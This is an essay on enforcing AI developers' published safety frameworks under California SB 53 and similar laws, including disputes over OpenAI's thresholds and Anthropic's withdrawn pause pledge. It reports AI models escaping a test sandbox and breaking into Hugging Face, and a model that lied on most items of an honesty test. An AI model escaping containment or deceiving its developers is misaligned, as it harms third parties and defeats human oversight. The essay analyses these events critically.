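Most large developers had a safety framework before the act, and some now have two. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the new document much thinner because it defines risk levels without tying firm safeguards to them. Anthropic later weakened the older policy, which it could do without changing the document it had written for the law.

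OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework, but it is less clear which of them is legally binding. Press reports in February described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, while reports in July described it as voluntary.

The statute gives some support to either description. It requires a developer to follow "its own frontier AI framework" and defines a framework by its contents. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition because it contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But a developer could argue that the framework it must follow is the one it published to comply with the statute. If courts accept that argument, the most detailed safety promises could be the hardest to enforce.

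Even then, a voluntary policy would have legal consequences. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a developer writes "we do not release models above this threshold" in a voluntary policy while releasing such models, the Attorney General could challenge the statement without having to show that the policy is the developer's official framework.

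### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

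New York's lawmakers first passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own policies allowed it. The amendments removed that rule and brought New York's law close to California's, so developers in New York will mainly be accountable for doing what they said they would do.

The European Union's law is stricter, at least as written. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

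The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to describe their approach, set criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold back a model that fails the criteria. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on this chapter and shows how a hypothetical developer would identify risks, analyse them and decide whether to accept them.

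Signatories still write their own criteria, so in Europe, too, much depends on how those criteria are worded. The first public dispute over such wording began in California about five weeks after SB 53 took effect.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations. It solved 80% of the attack scenarios in simulated networks, while its predecessor solved 53%. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model belonged at High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

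When a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to tighten security and guard against misuse by customers. The disputed clause calls for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use, when a model might deceive OpenAI's own staff or sabotage their work.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The watchdog argued that the model's High rating for hacking ability was enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It argued that the clause applies only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that the model hadn't shown such autonomy.

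OpenAI had already given this interpretation in a note deep in the system card. It conceded there that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that a High rating alone triggers the safeguards, and said it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

Other readers disagreed about whether the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is better evidence because its author had no stake in the later argument. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but adds "probably". So the Midas Project's reading was the more natural one, but the wording had already left a careful outsider with some doubt.

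Which reading is right matters because OpenAI had little in place that could have satisfied the clause. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring doesn't prevent harm as an adequate safeguard for internal use would, but thought it suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

OpenAI's own reading also had a problem, because the company had no robust test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, backed by the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The model's failure on every challenge in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks supported OpenAI's conclusion, but other evidence in the same system card counted against it. OpenAI wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon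 autonomy", and a US government testing body saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense. But OpenAI was uncertain about both hacking and autonomy, and it assumed the worst only about hacking. It treated its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to assume that the safeguards weren't needed. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the clause would have applied on either reading.

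### Who should bear the cost of an unclear promise

One reason to hold OpenAI responsible for the unclear clause is that it could have fixed the clause by adding half a sentence, whereas outsiders could only guess at what it meant. California has a similar rule for contracts. As a last resort, courts should read an uncertain term against whoever caused the uncertainty. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the reasoning applies more strongly to it because the public had no chance to ask for clearer words, as a business signing a contract can.

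The sellers of the Golfing Gizmo couldn't rely on their private understanding of "completely safe." SB 53 supports a similar rule for AI developers, since its closing provisions require courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes. The duty to follow a published framework would achieve very little if a developer could choose the most convenient meaning after its model was ready.

OpenAI has some good replies. It rewrote the framework in early 2025, before California had passed a law making it enforceable, and staff who write a voluntary policy don't draft like lawyers. Courts are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. And if developers are penalized for every loose phrase, they may write shorter frameworks that commit to less, which would leave the public worse off.

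The first reply is much weaker given that OpenAI had three months to reread its own policy between the governor's signature and the start of the law. The second is a reason to keep the penalty small, which the act allows by tying the amount to severity, but not to accept the developer's reading. The worry about emptier frameworks is serious, but it is a better reason to set minimum standards for what a framework must contain than to let developers interpret the good ones loosely.

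A sensible rule would hold a developer to the stricter reading until it publishes a clearer text. This would put little burden on an honest developer, because SB 53 lets it change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI's "clarification" doesn't settle the dispute in its favour, because it only clarifies the old text if OpenAI's reading was already correct. If the Midas Project's reading was correct, OpenAI's note changed the policy, and a note in a system card is not a published revision of the framework.

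The system card could itself be a misleading statement. Its introduction says that the High rating means "activating the associated safeguards", and a reader who stopped there would assume that OpenAI had activated all of them. OpenAI has a stronger case here, because it disclosed its interpretation in the same document and its belief might well count as honest and reasonable. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

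Like OpenAI, xAI has relied on a limit that its own rules didn't state. According to Gallagher, xAI, the maker of Grok, adopted a rule in August 2025 against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 hadn't yet taken effect, so xAI risked only its reputation.

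### Had OpenAI's models become "Critical"?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it hadn't released, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure started a second dispute, in which critics asked whether the models had passed the framework's highest threshold, "Critical", as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*.

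A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading also suggested it did, because the models had worked through a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. But he also saw room for doubt, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones in this attack may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker deep control of a computer's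 operating system.

OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. That was reasonable as an answer about the causes of the attack, which take time to establish, but less satisfying about the threshold, because a pledge to halt development is useful only if the developer decides quickly whether it applies.

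The February dispute was about the meaning of a clause that outsiders could read as well as OpenAI could. The July dispute was mainly about what the models could do, and OpenAI had nearly all the evidence. Under its framework, the pledge applies when a model under development "reaches" the threshold, whether or not OpenAI announces it. If an unrated model had reached the threshold, OpenAI would have been breaking its pledge by continuing, but this would be extremely hard to prove from outside.

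Under SB 53, the public gets little information about a model that a developer uses only internally. The developer has to publish a risk summary only when it makes a model available to others. For internal models, it sends confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a later model, Astra, met the threshold. It called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so neither model in the attack had that rating when OpenAI disclosed what they had done. It decided on Astra's rating after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. The delay may have been careful science, but it shows that a developer with a strict rule can still go weeks without being bound by it while deciding whether it applies.

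The attack also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy in the ordinary sense. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, so both of its conditions for the misalignment safeguards now seemed to be met. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring, and Constantin put the computing overhead at about 20%. An overhead that large gives developers an obvious reason to interpret the conditions for safeguards narrowly.

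### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. The suit concerns both what OpenAI said about its testing and what its models did. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* singles out OpenAI's assurances that it robustly monitored its models and that it tested them in secure research environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

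Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading. The complaint says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

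The allegation about monitoring is stronger than the one about sandboxes. A company can honestly describe a sandbox as secure and still be surprised by an unknown flaw. Weeks of missed signs and a call from the victim, if that is what happened, are much harder to reconcile with "constant oversight".

OpenAI's February system card could help either side. In it, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of staff's use of coding models worked only after the fact. OpenAI could argue that it had been open about the limits of its oversight. Bonta could answer that OpenAI knew about the weakness five months before the attack, and that few people who heard its reassurances would have read the admission.

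The complaint's heading cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. Section 17200, California's unfair competition law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the speaker didn't intend to deceive. Section 3494 lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance because its conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

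These older laws suit the case better than SB 53 does. SB 53 deals with harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has suggested that the break-in caused that much. A model's escape counts as a reportable incident under the act only in limited circumstances, such as when it causes death or injury, or when the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Incidents in tests designed to provoke that deception don't count. OpenAI's models broke out during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers them.

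The available remedies also differ. The penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. Civil penalties under the unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation, but a company that repeats a claim to many customers may commit many violations, and 400 could bring the total to $1 million.

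SB 53 doesn't prevent such a suit. Its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so OpenAI couldn't defend itself by showing that it had complied with SB 53. A business practice is also "unlawful" under section 17200 if it breaks some other law, so California could use a breach of SB 53 as part of an unfair competition claim.

Under the nuisance claim, OpenAI owes the public safe testing whether or not it promised any. The complaint argues that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the patient who had never heard of the developer. It had no part in the test that harmed it, and would have been harmed just as much if OpenAI had never mentioned sandboxes. On this theory, OpenAI's assurances are mainly evidence of what it knew it should be doing.

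OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been transparent, and accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

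OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that it could test their full hacking ability. It also said that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face and that they got past controls meant to isolate them. This account may help OpenAI against a claim that it had no controls. It helps less against a claim that the controls were too weak, since OpenAI had deliberately removed some protections and was relying on the sandbox to make up for them.

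Pusateri's reply is mostly about improvements OpenAI made after July. Those improvements might persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they can't make an earlier statement true. If other labs have the same problem, secure testing may be difficult, which would have been a good reason for OpenAI to describe its own testing more cautiously.

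## Withdrawing a safety commitment

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework but also lets it rewrite that framework. Voluntary policies are even easier to change. The value of a safety commitment therefore depends partly on how the developer can withdraw it. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework any AI company published. In February 2026, after about two and a half years, Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

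### The pledge and its exits

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and set precautions for each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to take those precautions. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. The board could also amend the policy, but any change had to appear in the document before taking effect.

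Version 2, from October 2024, kept the pledge but added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic said that in this case it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote remained in the last revision of version 2. Yet the first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which made the promise in the summary much firmer than the footnote allowed.

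Anthropic had also dropped or loosened smaller commitments. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of insiders whom its security had to withstand, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that security standard. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but each change also made the policy easier to comply with.

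### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divides the old pledge into parts of very different strength.

Anthropic expects to achieve its plans for itself whatever other companies do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, it will maintain or improve its existing protections. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it plans ambitious security projects, thorough logging of its own AI development, and alignment assessments. These plans don't include a promise to hold back a model until the measures are good enough.

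That standard now appears in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe through misuse, theft or their own actions. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. In the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there are three cases:

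1. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
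3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Finally, the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", against which the company will grade itself. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October. A goal with a deadline and a stated level of confidence is partly a forecast of the company's own work. Missing it would have told the public something about Anthropic's forecasting, but would not have broken a commitment.

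Some firm duties remain, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and protecting staff who report violations. Unlike the old pledge, which was about outcomes, most of these duties are about procedure and disclosure. Four later revisions have not restored the pledge. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### Would a lone pause reduce the risk?

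Anthropic's main defence is that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy.

The argument holds only if a pause makes rival developers much more dangerous. Suppose three developers each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe this year, or about 3% in all. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 2%. If the pause leads the other two to add 1.6% each, the total rises to about 3.2%. With these invented numbers, a pause backfires only if it raises each rival's risk by more than about half. That could happen if the careful company's example and research matter a great deal to its rivals, but Version 3.4 doesn't estimate how much they do.

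It concedes that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", and a footnote in version 2 already provided an exit for that situation. Anthropic could have kept its pledge until a reckless competitor appeared, then used the footnote and explained why, but it removed the pledge in advance. In Anthropic's defence, a company can rarely see enough of its rivals' work to know when such a footnote applies, and a policy that everyone expects to lapse under pressure provides little assurance. But the argument about collective action doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to remove the pledge when it already had an exit.

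Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several voluntary steps towards a slower pace. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says the six-week delay applies to the model's release instead. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

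A delay of a few weeks is much shorter than the indefinite pause that the old policy could have required, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Even so, the episode suggests that a leading company can afford to act alone for a while. Nolan notes that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by about 7% after the announcement.

The pause also shows what the public lost when Anthropic withdrew the pledge. Under the old policy, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met its published conditions for continuing. Now they have no grounds for complaint if Anthropic ends the pause early. In the same essay, Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This statement sets no threshold, test or procedure, and depends entirely on what the company believes.

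### Did the old triggers discourage candour?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a second defence. He argues that rigid triggers gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. If declaring a model dangerous could halt the business, staff would be under pressure to find that it wasn't, and the policy would distort the risk assessments it relied on.

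Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A company making such judgements has a lot of room to resolve doubts in its own favour. As a precaution, though, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to publish in some form if the model had crossed the threshold.

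The new policy's threshold for automated research is met if, among other things, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, and a plausible cause is that AI is doing much of the research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models. Karnofsky's theory predicts that this would happen once a declaration no longer threatened to stop the company.

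But other explanations fit too. Anthropic made the declaration in an amended filing for its share offering, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over important omissions from such a filing, as they did in *Omnicare*, so the company's lawyers had their own reasons to want the declaration. The declaration may also have come late. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), for which it had access to private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold is 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned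 towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

Anthropic had meanwhile revised the definition twice, in April and July. The July revision specified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. That may well be the better definition, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". People can still argue about where the threshold lies, and the main effect of removing the pause was to reduce what Anthropic must do if it loses such an argument. The declaration commits the company to the security projects, logging and assessments it had planned, and to a delay only if one of the cases involving competitors applies.

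### Honesty about a promise one won't keep

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explain why they came to see version 3.0 more positively than they did at first. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. They also value the Risk Reports and Roadmap for telling the public more about what Anthropic is doing, although both still rely largely on self-reporting. They worry most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. In their view, whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

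This is a good reason to withdraw a pledge that a company no longer means to keep. Leaving it in place would mislead people, and the deception would do the most damage when a dangerous model was ready and everyone expected a pause. But being open about the change doesn't settle whether Anthropic still has an obligation from the original pledge. Someone who tells a friend in March that they won't be able to repay a loan in June has behaved much better than someone who says nothing until June, but they still owe the money. Whether Anthropic is in a similar position depends on whether its pledge created an obligation in the first place.

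### Had Anthropic promised not to move the line?

Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argue that people relied on Anthropic's pledge and that its staff had described it to them as binding. Someone worried about AI might have joined Anthropic, recommended it to others or stopped campaigning against it because its policy seemed to guarantee that it would stop in time. These people can't get back the years they spent acting on that belief. If staff offered the policy as a reason to trust the company, the company shouldn't now use the policy's caveats to justify withdrawing the pledge.

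Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies that the policy stated clear lines but did not promise never to move them. In his view, the policy was valuable because everyone could see the lines and object if Anthropic moved them, which is what happened. Every version of the policy provided for amendment, which supports his reading. Companies also learn, and it would have been foolish to promise in 2023 never to revise a policy about technology that nobody yet understood.

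Karnofsky likewise writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically said it might do so if other developers weren't making similar commitments. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released.

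Hubinger is right about what the policy said, but many people understood it the way the critics describe. Scanlon would expect a company that carelessly gave this impression to at least warn the people relying on it, even if it had made no promise. Anthropic could have done that at almost any time after 2023 by putting the right to amend next to the pledge, in equally plain words. Instead, it kept calling the policy a public commitment in the policy's opening sentence. Remarks by individual staff count for less, but they matter if senior people made them, or if the company knew about them and found them useful for recruitment.

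### Does a right to amend cancel the commitment?

A sceptic might say that "we will pause, unless we change the policy" means only "we will pause if we want to". Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the person making it entirely free to perform or not, and courts won't enforce such a promise.

But a company that can amend a commitment is usually still bound by it until it does. Before Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had to follow the policy or admit to a breach. To amend it, the company had to persuade its board, consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to represent the public interest), and publish the new text. Each step gave someone the chance to object. The commitment was therefore a promise to follow certain rules until the company openly replaced them.

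A commitment that the developer can amend is enough for many purposes. If a developer promises to delete customers' data after 30 days and reserves the right to change the period, customers can leave when it does. A pause pledge is different because it matters only when the developer badly wants to go ahead, which is also when the developer is most likely to amend it. A freely amendable pause pledge therefore gives the public an early warning and makes backing out embarrassing, but it offers little assurance that the developer will pause.

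A California employment case shows how a court might decide when a company can withdraw a commitment. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a policy of finding new jobs for managers whose positions disappeared, and said it would keep the policy as long as there was no material change in its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, although no such change had occurred, and some of the managers sued. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a divided Supreme Court of California held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't interfere with benefits that employees have already earned.

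Anthropic's position looks similar, since it withdrew an open-ended policy before the event that was supposed to justify withdrawing it. The case doesn't govern the RSP, which isn't an employment contract, but the court's conditions are a sensible guide to what people can expect of a company that changes its mind. Under those conditions, a company may end a policy if it warns people and doesn't take back what they have already earned.

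### What notice, reasons and timing can repair

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect, whereas Pacific Bell gave its managers about six months' notice. Anthropic's current version still allows same-day publication, because it requires the company to share a new text "prior to or on its effective date". SB 53 is even less strict, since it lets a developer publish a change after making it.

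Longer notice would have helped people who could still act on it. With three months' warning, employees who had joined because of the pledge could have argued against the change while it was still a proposal, or looked for other work. Legislators who thought voluntary pledges made a law unnecessary could have reconsidered. But notice would not have helped someone who turned down another career in 2023, because they had already made that choice.

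Anthropic did much better at giving reasons. It announced the change, published its argument, and said plainly what it could no longer commit to. Good reasons don't compensate anyone, but they let outsiders judge whether the company changed its mind because of new facts or because the promise had become inconvenient. Critics can also hold the company to those reasons later. Anthropic had said that a lone pause might make the world less safe, so it needed to explain why it paused alone in November.

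The timing of the withdrawal is harder to judge. By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before any model had triggered it, so it didn't escape an obligation that already applied. That is much better than amending the policy on the day a dangerous model finished training. But Anthropic acted two weeks after saying that it was struggling to rule out having reached one threshold, and less than nine months before declaring that it had met a related one. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, with its own required safeguards. The two definitions differ, so nobody can be sure that the old policy would have stopped Anthropic in November. Anthropic would at least have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. Even if it acted in good faith, a company should expect people to notice when it gives up a promise shortly before the promise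 begins to constrain it.

### Could people who relied on the pledge sue?

People who relied on the pledge have no contract containing it, so their best legal argument would be promissory estoppel, which lets courts enforce some promises because someone relied on them, even if that person gave nothing in return. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* makes a promise binding if the speaker should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, it does so, and injustice can be avoided only by enforcing it. California courts look for a clear and unambiguous promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a resulting loss.

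An engineer might have chosen Anthropic in 2024 over a job that paid $100,000 a year more because she believed Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic could have foreseen that she would rely on the pledge, since Amodei has written that many candidates joined because of some responsible practice of the company's, and that he asked them to give that reason to the firms they turned down. Her claim would still face serious problems. The pledge was clear about pausing but came with a right to amend, so a court might find it unreasonable to rely on it as permanent. Her best reply would be that the senior manager who recruited her had told her the pledge was binding, which would make the promise more personal and perhaps clearer.

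She would then have to prove a loss. The lower salary cost her $200,000 over two years, but if she received shares, she may have made far more than that when Anthropic went public. Her real complaint is probably that she spent two years helping to build something she now considers dangerous, and courts have no obvious way to measure that loss in money.

Even if the engineer won, she couldn't expect a judge to order Anthropic to pause. Section 90 allows courts to limit the remedy as justice requires. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), the Supreme Court of California let a builder wrongly denied a public contract recover the cost of preparing its bid, but not the profit it would have made. The engineer would likewise recover at most what she lost by relying on the commitment.

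A business customer could more easily prove a financial loss, but would have to explain why it relied on a policy about catastrophic risk when buying software for a routine task such as drafting letters. Reliance by others, such as legislators, was probably more important and is even harder for a court to remedy. If a legislator dropped a bill because leading companies had promised to restrain themselves, the public would bear the loss and the legislator would have no damages to claim. Promissory estoppel protects people who changed their own position because of a promise and were worse off for it, and it wasn't designed for promises made to everyone.

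### OpenAI's clause about competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an exit clause much like the footnote in Anthropic's version 2. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

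OpenAI's policy differs most from Anthropic's current policy when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI is committed to strict safeguards by default and needs evidence that a rival is dangerous before it can loosen them. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has evidence that its rivals are either well behind or being careful. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI keeps its safeguards and Anthropic has no duty to delay. The evidence will usually be unclear, since developers keep their best models and their security secret. Anthropic warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

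OpenAI's clause also limits how far standards can fall. If a rival has weak safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own but must keep them stronger than the rival's. A rival with the same clause couldn't then cite OpenAI's change to justify relaxing its safeguards further, because they would already be the weaker of the two. But OpenAI decides whether the clause's conditions are met, and it can amend the whole framework. A single reckless company that never made a promise could also lower the standard for everyone else.

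Even so, a specific exit clause is fairer to people who rely on a commitment than a general right to amend it. They can read the clause beforehand, estimate how likely a reckless competitor is to appear, and decide how much to rely on the commitment. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards when no such competitor existed, they could say that it had broken its own rule. If the company could rewrite its policy for any reason, they would have to predict its future opinions.

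## Signatures and certificates

On 27 January 1986, Allan McDonald was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the next day's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. He directed the booster rocket project at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, and his job at the launch was to sign and submit an official form, according to LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald*. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because they feared that the freezing night ahead would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept burning gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. NASA officials, who had planned a record 15 missions that year, objected. Thiokol's managers conferred privately for half an hour, then told NASA to go ahead.

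NASA then asked for the approval in writing. McDonald declined to sign it (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Utahn Allan McDonald dies*, 2021), and his superior, Joe Kilminster, signed instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

NASA had already heard Thiokol's answer by telephone, so it learned nothing about the rockets from the signed fax. But the fax had a name, a date and a text that nobody could change afterwards, so the presidential commission that investigated the disaster could read exactly what Kilminster had signed. In a single page, Thiokol conceded that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier launch, called the temperature evidence inconclusive, and recommended launching.

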